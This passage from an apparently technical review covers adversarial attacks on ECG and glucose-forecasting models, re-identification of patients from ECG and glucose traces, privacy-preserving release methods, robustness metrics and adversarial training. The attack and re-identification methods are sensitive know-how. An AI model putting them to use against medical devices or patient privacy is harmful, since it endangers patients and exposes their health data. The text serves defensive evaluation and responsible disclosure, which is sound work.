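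Such an attack also changes the signal in a direction largely unrelated to identity. Ki and colleagues compared the gradient of a diagnostic classifier's loss, which FGSM and PGD follow, with the gradients for classifiers of identity, sex and age. The average angle between them over 4,000 windows was 89.8 degrees, so a small step that changes the diagnosis should barely affect the identification. They point out that two random directions in a signal of 2,000 samples are nearly perpendicular anyway, but the patient stays recognisable whether or not the angle is a coincidence.

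Their own tool, REAN, is in effect an adversarial attack on the identity classifier. It adds a bounded change to the signal that hides the person's identity without changing a diagnostic classifier's answer. Identification fell to zero with almost no loss in diagnostic accuracy, but when the researchers trained a new classifier on REAN's output, it identified the person in 88.6 percent of windows. They call this a worst case because the attacker needs altered signals with names attached, but anyone with a copy of REAN and some named ECGs could make them. The original sex classifier was right only 14.2 percent of the time on the altered signals, so an attacker could reverse its answers and be right 85.8 percent of the time.

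A tester who uses a tool like this should run it before generating the attack. REAN can move a sample by up to 8 percent of the window's range, or 0.12 mV for a window spanning 1.5 mV. That is 12 times the perturbation budget of Han and colleagues, so running it afterwards could erase the attack.

### How well an ECG identifies its owner

In a linkage attack, someone who holds named ECGs, perhaps from a leak or a wearable service, looks for the same people in a dataset without names. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, simulated this with five public databases. The attacker does not know which of the named people also appear in the public data. The attacker trains a model on the named ECGs, then uses it to propose a name for each anonymous recording, rejecting the match if the model's confidence is too low.

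The attack had a reported accuracy of 85 percent among 109 participants. At the best confidence threshold, it assigned an identity to 15.6 percent of the people who were not in its data and failed to identify 12.8 percent of those who were.

The 85 percent figure probably overstates the threat. In the paper's comparison of attackers, accuracy was 74 percent with the partial knowledge described above and 86 percent for an attacker who could train on the whole public dataset. (The listed databases also add up to 106 people, not 109.) The test was also easier than a real linkage attack because Wang and colleagues took the attacker's ECGs from the same databases as the targets. MIT-BIH has a single half-hour recording for nearly everyone, so the model could learn a person's ECG from one part of a session and recognise it in another, with the electrodes still in place. The databases also cover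 different diseases and equipment, so a model could narrow down the candidates by recognising which database an ECG came from.

A much larger study avoids most of these problems. Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data*, used 864,283 ECGs from 72,455 patients at a Boston hospital. They trained a network to place two ECGs from the same person close together and ECGs from different people far apart. Then they took one ECG from a known person and searched for that person's other ECG in datasets of increasing size. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the closest match was that person's ECG.

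| ECGs in the dataset | ECG alone | With sex and ten-year age band |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.2 | 91.4 |
| 1,000 | 62.6 | 78.4 |
| 10,000 | 45.0 | 60.6 |
| 20,000 | 40.0 | 54.7 |

Success with the ECG alone fell by about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in dataset size. If that trend continued, the success rate would be roughly 13 percent in a dataset of 800,000 ECGs, the size of MIMIC-IV-ECG, still far better than guessing. Patients in a release of 250 attacked ECGs would be far more exposed. Leaving out age and sex would help, but then nobody could check whether a model is less robust for older patients or for women.

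An attacker can also tell which matches to trust. Macierzanka and colleagues did this by measuring the gap between the closest match and the runner-up. In datasets of 1,000 ECGs, the gap was large enough for 95 percent certainty in 28.9 percent of searches, and 98.7 percent of those matches were correct. But the person was always in the dataset, and the certainty score might be much less reliable for an attacker who doesn't know whether that's true. The ECGs were also 12-lead recordings from a single hospital, so the results may not apply to ECGs from a watch.

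### How well a glucose trace identifies its owner

The evidence on CGM data is thinner. Herrero's *Identifying CGM Data Using Machine Learning* set out to show that standard methods can recognise an individual's readings. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, a review by Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), reports that the accuracy was 86.8 percent on REPLACE-BG, which has 226 participants. Herrero's team trained a separate classifier for each participant to decide whether a trace belonged to that person, so the figure is not the rate of picking the right person out of 226. The method worked best with 15 days of readings. If such a classifier wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects traces at the same rate, it will accept the traces of about 30 of the other 225 participants.

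A single two-hour window of 24 readings should reveal much less than 15 days of data. But adversarial datasets often contain overlapping windows, and a reader can match the shared readings to join these into one long trace, even if the tester has removed the patient numbers. Choosing windows hours apart makes this harder. An attacker would also need a named trace to compare, which could come from a data breach, and Herrero notes that open-source platforms such as Nightscout and OpenAPS have increased the risk of breaches.

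### From a unique pattern to a name

Hallaj and colleagues distinguish re-identification from "pseudo-reidentification", two things that these studies tend to conflate. In pseudo-reidentification, a model finds a pattern distinctive enough to single out one record, but nobody knows whose it is. Re-identification also requires a link to a name, such as a hospital file or a leaked account. Most of the accuracy figures in the literature concern pseudo-reidentification. They still matter, because re-identification may become possible years later, after a breach somewhere else.

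High accuracy in a small closed group is weak evidence of accuracy in a large population, where the attacker has no ECGs from most people. If an attacker holds named ECGs from ten of the 1,000 people in a public dataset, then with the error rates of Wang and colleagues, the attack would recognise about nine of the ten but also attach names to about 154 of the other 990. Only about one match in 19 would involve someone the attacker has on file. An attacker is in a much stronger position if they already know that a particular neighbour took part in the study, or if they can check matches against age, sex or a known diagnosis.

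### Forms of release

| Form of release | What recipients get | What protects patients | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data use agreement | Original and altered signals | A contract and a check on who is asking | Delay, and some testers can't qualify |
| Attack code and seeds | Instructions for rebuilding the examples | The source dataset's own access rules | Every user needs the source data and a matching setup |
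| Synthetic signals | Signals that belong to no real person | Distance from the training records, if it holds up | Uncertain realism, labels and privacy |
| Differential privacy | Noisy statistics, or output from a model trained with noise | A mathematical limit on what one person's data can reveal | Accuracy, especially for individual signals |
| Federated testing or training | Scores or model parameters | Signals stay in each hospital | Coordination, and nobody outside can inspect the examples |

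A data use agreement leaves the signals unchanged, so it is the best choice for robustness research if recipients follow its terms. It is also familiar. Of the 20 CGM datasets in *Availability of open dynamic glycemic data in the field of diabetes research* (Del Giudice, 2025), 13 required a request form and seven were free to download.

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins chose the second form for IoMT-SecAlarmBench, so its users rebuild the dataset from code and seeds. To rebuild optimised attacks, users also need the exact version of the source data, the target model's parameters and the same software, because a tiny rounding difference can flip the sign of a gradient close to zero. A tester can publish a checksum (a short code calculated from the file) for each example so that users can confirm they have rebuilt the same signal. Rounding the values to the recorder's resolution first prevents harmless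 differences from changing the checksum.

Publishing the perturbations separately may still expose patient information. The gradient depends on the patient's signal, so the perturbation may show where each heartbeat fell. The target model's parameters can also retain information about its training data.

### Synthetic signals and tests for leaks

A generative model learns from real recordings and produces new ones. If it has memorised a patient's signal, it may produce a close copy. The usual check is a membership inference attack, an attempt to infer whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The simplest version measures how close the record is to the nearest synthetic one.

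*Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of these attacks on four generators trained on intensive care records. The records combined nine measurements, including heart rate and glucose, but no ECG waveforms or CGM traces. When a generator was trained on more than 500 records, no attack did better than chance. With fewer records, some attacks worked, and the diffusion model leaked the most. Data from other hospitals helped the attacker about as much as data from the same one, so restricting access to the original hospital's records would not have prevented the attacks.

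This is encouraging for large collections, though the attacks may have been weak. Two of them failed on larger training sets even when the researchers gave them the real training data instead of synthetic data, which should have made the task easy. Zhumagambetov and colleagues expect the safety margin to shrink as attacks improve. An average near chance can also hide a few unusual patients whom the model has memorised. A generator trained on OhioT1DM or MIT-BIH would learn from only 12 or 47 people, respectively.

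Direct tests on ECG and CGM signals are harder to interpret. *High-Fidelity Synthetic ECG Generation via Mel-Spectrogram Informed Diffusion Training* (2025) describes a generator trained on PTB-XL that beat an earlier one by 4 to 8 percent on every privacy measure, but this doesn't show whether either generator is safe. If the measures only compare distances between real and synthetic records, they may be weak evidence of privacy, because attacks can succeed even when such distances look reassuring, according to *Neighborhood Watch* (2026).

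Some measures overstate the privacy risk. In a 2026 competition on synthetic medical images, nearly every generator that produced plausible anatomy got close to the worst possible score for re-identification. *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (2026) suggests that a good generator covers the full range of anatomy, so every real patient will resemble some synthetic image. A sensible control is to run the same test on patients whose images were not used to train the generator. If they match just as well, the matches reflect coverage rather than memorisation.

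Many researchers don't test synthetic patient data for privacy leaks. *Methods for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data*, a systematic review, found that 19 studies, or 53 percent, had assessed privacy. In *Generative Modeling for Physiological Signals*, Bao, Kamavuako and Chatterjee (2026) sort the evidence from 256 studies into levels ranging from signal similarity to robustness, none of which is privacy. The openly available dataset *Synthetic Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Signals* (Cichosz, 2021) contains 40,000 days of synthetic readings, but its description gives no leak test results. According to *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, no objective method can certify that a synthetic dataset is anonymous, which leaves its legal status unclear under HIPAA and the GDPR.

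Synthetic signals also make a robustness test less convincing. Each signal is labeled with whatever the generator was asked to produce, but Bao and colleagues warn that a generated ECG can look rhythmic while its intervals or beat shapes are wrong, so cardiologists would have to check the signals both before and after the attack. A model may also be more or less robust on synthetic signals than on real ones, so a tester should compare results on the public synthetic set with results on a private set of real recordings before relying on the synthetic set.

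### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any result can depend on one person. A release procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set of results $S$,

$$P\big(M(D) \in S\big) \le e^{\varepsilon_p}\,P\big(M(D') \in S\big) + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon_p$ is the privacy budget, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller $\varepsilon_p$ gives more protection. Zhumagambetov and colleagues cite a recommendation of 0.01, 0.1 or at most about $\ln 3$. If we ignore $\delta$, an attacker who starts with even odds that someone is in the data can become at most 75 percent sure when $\varepsilon_p$ is $\ln 3$, and at most 99.97 percent sure when it is 8. Zhumagambetov and colleagues also describe a synthetic financial dataset with a claimed budget of 8 that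 contained real names and phone numbers.

The amount of noise needed to protect patients depends on what the tester publishes. Suppose the tester publishes a robust accuracy measured on 1,000 patients, each counted once as a success or a failure. One patient can change this score by at most 0.1 percentage points. The standard method, which adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, then needs noise averaging only 0.09 points at a privacy parameter of $\ln 3$, so the score remains useful. If the tester instead publishes one person's trace of 24 glucose readings, each between 40 and 400 mg/dL, replacing that person could change every reading by up to 360 mg/dL. The same method would then need noise averaging about 7,900 mg/dL per reading, which would make the trace useless.

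Ki and colleagues' experiment with noisy ECGs supports the same conclusion, although they did not relate their noise to a value of $\varepsilon_p$. Gaussian noise cut the identification rate from 96.4 to 5.8 percent, still about ten times chance, and the accuracy of rhythm classification from 97.8 to 77.0 percent. Always answering "normal" would have been as accurate, since about 77 percent of the windows were normal.

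A developer can instead add the noise while training a generator and then release synthetic signals. Zhumagambetov and colleagues argue that this would make the signals less useful without improving privacy, since known attacks already fail against generators trained on enough data. The counterargument is that differential privacy also protects against attacks nobody has invented yet, which matters because a released dataset can't be recalled.

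### Keeping the signals in the hospital

In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the same model on its own patients and sends only the updated parameters to a coordinator, who averages them and sends the result back for another round. Robustness testing can work similarly. The tester sends the model and attack code to each hospital, which returns counts of successes and failures. If robust accuracy is 70 percent for 1,000 patients at one hospital and 40 percent for 200 at another, the combined figure is 780 out of 1,200, or 65 percent.

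The parameters can still leak patient information, so federated learning may need differential privacy as well. Counts reveal much less unless the groups are very small. The bigger drawback for a tester is that nobody outside the hospital can look at the altered signals, so each hospital has to find its own cardiologists to check that the signals still support the original diagnosis. Hallaj and colleagues describe a looser arrangement, federated access, in which each institution handles its own data requests. This gives institutions more control but takes more coordination and can lead to inconsistent rules.

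### AI-READI's layers

The AI-READI diabetes project collects ECGs, CGM readings, retinal images and other data from the same participants. Matching any one of these to a name could expose the rest of that participant's data.

Hallaj and colleagues, who include members of the project, describe two tiers. The public set is only for research on type 2 diabetes, and it leaves out postcodes, genetic sequences, health records, accident reports, medications, sex, race and ethnicity. The controlled set contains all the data and requires a data use agreement. The public set still has five layers of protection. Users log in through a service that verifies their identity, accept a licence, and attest word by word to its main terms. They describe their planned use, which the project posts online under their names. The project also watermarks each user's files so that it can trace a leak. The licence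 forbids users from trying to re-identify participants or sharing the data outside their institution.

The project had recorded 422 accesses by April 2025, so the layers have not kept everyone away, but they do exclude some people because the login service can't verify users outside academic institutions. Most of the layers deter misuse but don't prevent it, and a watermark helps only after someone discovers a leak.

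The licence rules out posting altered AI-READI traces, so a tester would have to publish code that rebuilds them instead. If the watermark changes the signal values, two users will start from slightly different originals, and their rebuilt examples won't match exactly. A tester should ask how the watermark works before using a very small perturbation budget.

### Does publishing an attack help attackers more?

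One argument for publishing attack code is that defenders need it to test their models against the attack, and others need it to check robustness scores. General methods such as PGD have been public for years, so withholding another implementation keeps little from attackers. They would also still need access to the sensor, the phone or the stored ECG file, which is usually harder to get than the code.

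The argument against publishing an attack is that attackers can use it at once, while a manufacturer has to fix the model, validate it and get the update to patients. Working code also lowers the skill required. *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a privacy attack, arguing that developers who release their models need to know about the risk, but leaves out the search step that a complete system for reconstructing data would need. Macierzanka and colleagues published their results but share their code only with qualified researchers on request. That may slow down a casual attacker, though the paper describes the method in some detail, and the restricted access to the hospital's ECGs is probably a bigger obstacle than the missing code.

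The risk of publishing adversarial material depends largely on how reusable it is. An altered recording made for one patient and one research model is of little use against anyone else. A universal perturbation such as SCAR's is far more useful to an attacker, who can apply it to other patients, and sometimes to other models, without understanding how it works. It seems reasonable to publish examples and code for research models straight away. If a universal perturbation works on a commercial product, or code targets one, the tester should tell the manufacturer first and allow time for a fix, as Bird and colleagues did when they disclosed their attack on a glucose sensor.

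Releasing re-identification code calls for more caution than releasing code that fools a classifier. A manufacturer can update a model, but patients can't change their ECGs, and no one can retrieve downloaded copies of a dataset.

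## Measuring robustness and judging a reported result

Suppose a model classifies 880 of 1,000 ECGs correctly, and an attack then changes the label of 74 percent of those 880, the success rate that Han and colleagues reported for SAP. About 651 become wrong and 229 stay right. Clean accuracy is 88 percent, attack success is 74 percent and robust accuracy is 23 percent. One formula links them:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success}) = 0.88 \times 0.26 \approx 0.23$$

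Robust accuracy counts all 1,000 recordings, but attack success counts only the 880 that the model classified correctly before the attack. The two are easy to mix up. Wiedeman and Wang, for example, compare Han's 74 percent with a 33 percent error rate for an ordinary ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. The 33 percent comes from their PGD results and includes recordings the ensemble got wrong without any attack. Under SAP with the same budget, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 83.8 to 68.9 percent, so the attack succeeded on only about 18 percent of the recordings it had classified correctly.

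A tester who runs several attacks should count a recording as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose a model correctly classifies 880 of 1,000 recordings before any attack. If one attack causes errors on 500 of those 880, another causes errors on 450, and 600 are misclassified under at least one of the two, robust accuracy is 28 percent. Reporting the attacks separately would give 38 and 43 percent.

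### Reading a curve of accuracy against epsilon

When two models are compared at a single perturbation budget, the choice of budget can determine which one looks better. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of four of Wiedeman and Wang's ensembles on the 2017 PhysioNet data under PGD.

| Ensemble | ε = 0 | 10 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8 | 66.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
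| Networks that each see different frequencies | 86.8 | 59.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial training | 83.4 | 78.6 | 53.3 | 25.8 | 9.6 |
| Adversarial training, with networks pushed to learn different features | 80.1 | 76.8 | 58.6 | 41.7 | 23.7 |

The best ensemble changes twice as the budget grows, so a reader should compare the models at the budget that matches the attacker in the threat model. If these budgets are in microvolts, as Jia and Liao's account of Han's attack suggests, they run from 0.01 to 0.1 mV. A change of 0.1 mV is as large as a small P wave, so some of the "errors" at that budget may be correct readings of a changed signal.

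A model that ignores its input is also a useful baseline for the curve. About 60 percent of the public PhysioNet recordings show normal rhythm, so a model that always predicts "normal" has a robust accuracy of about 60 percent at every budget. None of the four ensembles exceeds that at a budget of 50.

The curve of accuracy against perturbation budget should never rise. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so if accuracy goes up, the attack has missed errors it could have found.

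### Why average forecast error misleads

Forecasting papers usually report the root mean square error, which can barely move while an attack hides every low. Take 1,000 forecasts that are each wrong by 20 mg/dL, 40 of them made just before glucose falls below 70. If an attack raises the error to 50 mg/dL on those 40 and leaves the rest alone, the overall error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{960 \times 20^2 + 40 \times 50^2}{1000}} = 22 \text{ mg/dL}$$

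If the larger errors are all upwards, a person heading for 60 mg/dL sees a forecast of 110.

Missed hypoglycemia, counted by episode rather than by reading, is a more useful measure. If a forecaster warns of 120 out of 200 episodes in time, but only 90 under attack, its recall falls from 60 to 45 percent, and the attack has hidden a quarter of the episodes it would have caught. The tester has to keep the alarm cutoff that the developer set on clean data, and should also report false alarms, because a forecaster can miss few episodes just by sounding the alarm very often.

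For doses, a tester can count crossings from a safe decision to an unsafe one:

$$\text{crossing rate} = \frac{\text{decisions that were safe before the attack and unsafe after it}}{\text{decisions that were safe before the attack}}$$

A clinician has to define what counts as unsafe. Suppose a correction dose is unsafe if it exceeds the dose calculated from the later glucose reading by more than one unit, using the earlier target of 110 mg/dL and correction factor of 50. If glucose turns out to be 120, the calculated dose is 0.2 units. A clean forecast of 140 gives 0.6 units, which is safe, but an attacked forecast of 190 gives 1.6, which is not. Shifting a forecast by the same 50 mg/dL from 60 to 110 adds no insulin but silences a low-glucose alarm, so the two kinds of harm need separate counts.

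Clinical error grids plot each glucose forecast against the actual value and divide the plot into zones by the likely consequence of the error. On the Parkes grid, researchers usually treat zones A and B as acceptable and C to E as clinically inaccurate. A tester can report how many forecasts an attack moves from A or B into C to E. A grid accounts for the glucose level at which an error occurs as well as the error's size, but a percentage over all forecasts can still hide errors at low glucose levels.

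### How forecasters perform without an attack

In *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri measured several of these things on data from four clinical trials. Their forecasters raised an alarm if any predicted glucose value in the next hour fell below a cutoff. The researchers tuned this cutoff on separate patients to give about two false alarms per person per day. They counted a low-glucose episode as caught if the alarm came at least 15 minutes before glucose went below 70 mg/dL for three readings in a row.

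Averaged over eight forecasters and the four trials, recall was 67.6 percent for most low-glucose episodes but only 49.5 percent for those that began within 30 minutes after an insulin bolus (a dose given all at once). The forecasters therefore missed about half of post-bolus lows without any attack, so an attack that hides half of them has achieved little. Testers need this baseline for each situation as well as overall.

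The results also show that forecasters with nearly equal scores on the usual measures can catch different shares of episodes. In the trial with participants aged 14 to 71, two models had 60-minute errors of 23.1 and 23.4 mg/dL, but one caught 91.6 percent of episodes and the other 78.4 percent. In the trial with children aged 6 to 13, one neural forecaster put 2.74 percent of its forecasts in zones C to E, and repeating the last reading put 2.69 percent there, but the neural forecaster caught 55.9 percent of episodes, compared with 42.5 percent for repeating the last reading.

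The models did worse on dosing. Namazi and Shakeri changed the background insulin in a simulator and tested whether the models could predict if glucose would rise or fall. Six of the models got the direction right less than 10 percent of the time, probably because they had learned that more insulin goes with higher glucose, since insulin pumps deliver more when glucose is high. Another model, DLinear, cannot use insulin data in its glucose forecast, so it would get a perfect robustness score against falsified insulin records but be useless for choosing a dose.

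### How a robustness claim fails

**Weak attacks can make a model look more robust than it is.** Many models that withstand FGSM fail against PGD, and even PGD can be weak if it takes too few steps or steps of the wrong size. A convincing paper shows that adding more steps and random starting points no longer lowers accuracy. ECG researchers have had warnings about this since at least 2021, when *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* cited two general works on the subject, *Adversarial risk and the dangers of evaluating against weak attacks* (2018) and *On adaptive attacks to adversarial example defenses* (2020).

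**Hidden gradients.** Some defences stop gradient attacks without making the model more robust. Suppose the three-sample model from the first section rounds every sample to the nearest 0.1 mV before computing the score. A tiny change to a sample usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero, PGD leaves the signal unchanged, and the model appears perfectly robust. But an attacker can ignore the rounding when choosing which direction to change each sample. With a budget of 0.06 mV, the signal becomes (0.04, 1.06, 0.26), which rounds to (0, 1.1, 0.3) and scores 0.9. This flips the answer to "atrial fibrillation" by a wider margin than the same attack would achieve without the rounding, when the score would be 0.38.

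Results usually show signs of hidden gradients. PGD may do no better than random noise, or worse than FGSM. A black-box attack may beat PGD, as SimBA did on the forecaster TimeMoE. Accuracy may stay high even under perturbations large enough to turn one patient's ECG into another's.

**An attack that ignores the defence.** A white-box test should attack the whole system, including any filter or detector. Wiedeman and Wang did this by adapting PGD and SAP to target all the networks in an ensemble at once. Jia and Liao describe no such adaptation for their defence CPR, which trains a network to rely on the P, QRS and T waves and ignore the rest of the trace. Their proof covers only perturbations outside those waves, so the obvious adapted attack would perturb only the waves. They also write that CPR matches the "certified robustness" of another defence, but their evidence is that both had an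 F1 score of 0.632 against SAP. Equal scores against one attack do not show equal certified robustness, which requires a proof about every perturbation within a budget.

**A budget without a physical unit can allow different voltage changes on different leads.** If a developer divides each lead by its highest value, a budget of 0.01 allows a change of 0.02 mV on a lead that peaks at 2 mV and 0.005 mV on one that peaks at 0.5 mV. Wiedeman and Wang's budgets run from 10 to 100 on one dataset and from 0.025 to 0.175 on the other, so a reader can't compare the two. Jia and Liao do better with SCAR, plotting attack success for limits of 0.02 to 0.60 mV. But those limits apply only to chest leads V2 to V6. The attack can always change the other leads by up to 0.1 mV, so it is still substantial at the lowest limit.

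**The same patient may appear in both the training and test data.** In MIT-BIH papers, a very high score combined with a random split of heartbeats is a sign of this. *BenchECG and xECG* (Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues, 2025) used a standard split by recording, and its best model had an F1 score of 0.677. Papers that split by beat often report accuracies above 98 percent. F1 and accuracy are different measures, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. The standard split also has some patient overlap, because records 201 and 202 come from the same person, but 201 is in the training half and 202 is in the test half.

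Overall accuracy can hide an attack's effect on rare classes. One common version of the MIT-BIH test set has 21,892 beats, including 18,118 normal beats, 556 premature beats from above the ventricles and 162 fusion beats. An attack that made the model misclassify every beat in the two rare classes would lower accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points.

### A checklist applied to one paper

Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built ECGadv, present a network called CASLCNet in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*. The network suppresses internal features that adversarial examples tend to activate, and its final layers limit how far a small change can move the output. They also used adversarial training. The abstract reports robust scores under PGD of 91.03 percent on MIT-BIH and 83.01 percent on CPSC2018, the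 Chinese 12-lead dataset.

| Check | CASLCNet |
|---|---|
| Does accuracy appear at several budgets? | Yes, but the headline score blends them with clean accuracy |
| Is the attack strong? | Apparently on MIT-BIH; not on CPSC2018 |
| Are there signs of hidden gradients? | Yes, on CPSC2018 |
| Did the researchers adapt an attack to the defence? | They describe none |
| Is the budget in millivolts? | No |
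| Are the test patients new to the model? | Probably not on MIT-BIH |
| Are there results for each class? | No |

On CPSC2018, accuracy was 84.89 percent with no attack, and at a budget of 0.01 neither white noise nor 100 steps of PGD changed it. FGSM raised it to 86.67 percent at that budget, but MI-FGSM, which repeats FGSM steps and carries over some momentum from one step to the next, cut it to 61.33 percent. Robust accuracy at 0.01 is therefore at most 61.33 percent. The same limit applies at the larger budget of 0.1, although PGD left accuracy at 74.67 percent there. SAP also raised accuracy instead of lowering it, to 86.44 percent at the largest budget.

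The final layers may be the cause. Each unit in them outputs the largest gap between its inputs and a set of stored values, so its gradient depends on only one input at a time. That could leave PGD with very little gradient information to follow, although a badly chosen step size could also weaken the attack.

On MIT-BIH, stronger attacks lower accuracy more, as expected. At a budget of 0.1, accuracy is 91.6 percent under white noise, 89.6 under FGSM, 88.4 under MI-FGSM and 85.3 under PGD. At 0.3, PGD lowers it to 23.2 percent. The data have two problems, however. First, the training and test sets probably share patients. Every class divides almost exactly 80 to 20 between them, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had kept patients apart, because a few patients supply most of the rare beats. Second, Chen, Si and colleagues repeated rare beats in the test set to balance the classes,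 so a handful of fusion beats may count many times.

The 91.03 percent is a combined score, not an accuracy under any attack. Calculating from the paper's own figures, it matches the square root of the product of clean accuracy and average accuracy for budgets from 0 to 0.1. But the paper gives 0.3 as the maximum budget for MIT-BIH, and the same calculation up to 0.3 gives about 78 percent. For CPSC2018, applying the ceiling from MI-FGSM lowers the score from 83 percent to at most about 74 percent.

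The defence still seems to help on MIT-BIH, where adding adversarial training raised PGD scores from 53 to 91 percent and the attack seems sound. But the paper is weak evidence about new patients, and its CPSC2018 score is too high.

### Natural noise is a different test

Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, took 2,678 ECGs showing normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or ST depression, filtered them, and added real recordings of baseline wander, electrode movement and motion artefact. They turned each signal into an image for the network to classify, either a scalogram, which shows the signal's frequencies over time, or an attractor, which shows the shape of its waves.

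Adding baseline wander to the test signals lowered the F1 score of a network trained on clean signals by less than 0.04. Adding electrode movement, motion artefact or all three kinds of noise together lowered it by about 0.1 with scalograms and nearly 0.2 with attractors, and the drop was largest for normal ECGs. Training on the noisy signals removed most of the drop. With scalograms, the F1 score was 0.79 when the network was trained and tested on clean signals and 0.77 when it was trained and tested on signals with all three kinds of noise.

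The combined noise was 5 to 10 decibels weaker than the signal, so its typical amplitude was about a third to a half of the ECG's. For an ECG with a typical (root mean square) amplitude of 0.2 mV, that is 0.06 to 0.11 mV, at least six times the limit in Han and colleagues' attack. Their attack still reduced accuracy from 88 to about 23 percent. The comparison is rough because the networks and tasks differ, but the gap is far too wide for those differences alone to explain.

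Venton and colleagues suggest that converting ECGs to images might also protect against adversarial attacks, because tiny changes to the signal would hardly alter the image, but they didn't test this. An attacker could probably compute gradients through the conversion to a scalogram, so only an attack adapted to do this would show whether the conversion protects the model.

Newer noise tests have the same limitation. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) reports no statistically significant change in accuracy under random noise down to 12 decibels. It recomputed every input from the noisy waveform, including an image and a set of measurements, which is good practice for adversarial tests too. In *TRACE* (2026), the new model stayed ahead on two of the datasets under random noise and missing leads, but slow drift changed the ranking of the models. If the ranking depends on the kind of natural disturbance,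 it is unlikely to predict the ranking under an attack.

### What the foundation model benchmarks measure

Lunelli and colleagues built BenchECG to compare ECG foundation models on ten tasks, none of which is an adversarial test. The tasks include diagnosing disease, finding heartbeats, detecting sleep apnea and estimating age and the risk of death. For most classification tasks, the score is the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. Several tasks do test models under changed conditions. For example, models learn to estimate age from Brazilian ECGs and are then tested on patients in the United States, Germany and China.

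*Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the usual F1 scores and analyzes the models' internal features, but it doesn't test the models with attacks or added noise. The analysis checks whether recordings group together by diagnosis or by source dataset. ECG-JEPA separated the datasets almost perfectly and the diagnoses poorly. This suggests the model may do worse on recordings from new hospitals, but it doesn't show how small a perturbation would change a label.

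Other evaluations cover missing leads. In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model to handle noise and any subset of the 12 leads. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) compares eight models on lead I alone. Five of them had an AUROC between 50 and 54 percent on the full set of PTB-XL labels, barely better than guessing.

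An adversarial test could reveal differences between models that score almost the same on these benchmarks. After fine-tuning, all the foundation models in BenchECG scored within 0.008 AUROC of one another on PTB-XL. Their weights are public, so a tester could run PGD and SAP on the same test recordings, report robust accuracy beside the existing scores, and state the perturbation budget in millivolts.

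## Training models to resist perturbations

Adversarial training is the most common defence against perturbations, and in the published comparisons on ECGs it has held up better than most of its rivals. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct labels of the altered signals. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimisation over an inner maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

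The inner part is an attack that searches within the budget for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss largest. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that worst-case loss, averaged over the training recordings.

### One training step and its cost

Shao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, trained a 13-layer network on the 2017 PhysioNet recordings. At each training step, they took 16 recordings and attacked the current model with five steps of PGD and five of SAP. They then updated the parameters once, giving equal weight to the loss on the originals and the loss on the altered copies. They included the originals to protect accuracy on unaltered recordings.

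The toy model from the first section shows what one update does. Its score for the normal heartbeat $(0.10,\ 1.00,\ 0.20)$ is $-0.4$, and FGSM with a budget of 0.05 mV raises this to 0.25, which means "atrial fibrillation". Suppose a logistic function turns the score into a probability. The model then gives atrial fibrillation a probability of 0.40 on the clean beat and 0.56 on the altered one. One gradient step on the average of the two losses, with a step size of 0.5, changes the model to

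$$z = -8.02x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 3.94x_3 - 1.64$$

The altered beat now scores $-0.27$, so the answer is "normal" again.

The attack takes up most of the training time. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so Shao and colleagues' recipe takes about 12 of these paired passes per update, while ordinary training takes one. A network that normally trains in six hours would need about three days. A faster variant updates the parameters after every attack step, using the same gradients for both the attack and the update. Shao and colleagues decided against it because the perturbations from the early steps are less smooth than the final one.

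### Why clean accuracy falls

The same update makes the toy model miss a beat it had classified correctly. The beat, $(0,\ 1.00,\ 0.20)$, has atrial fibrillation and no P wave. Its score falls from 0.4 to $-0.10$, so the model now misses it even without an attack. Including both kinds of beat in a batch, as real training would, does not remove the conflict, because an attacker with a budget of 0.05 mV can turn either beat into $(0.05,\ 1.00,\ 0.20)$, and no model can give one signal two different labels. Training against this budget teaches the model to stop relying on the P wave, the feature a cardiologist would look at.

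Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unperturbed signals by widely varying amounts. In Wiedeman and Wang's experiments, it lowered an ensemble's clean accuracy by only half a percentage point on the single-lead PhysioNet data, but from 80.3 to 58.4 percent on the 12-lead CPSC2018 data. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that their networks were too small for the more complex signals.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If training costs $c$ points of clean accuracy and gains $g$ points under attack, it pays off only when the share of attacked recordings exceeds

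$$a = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

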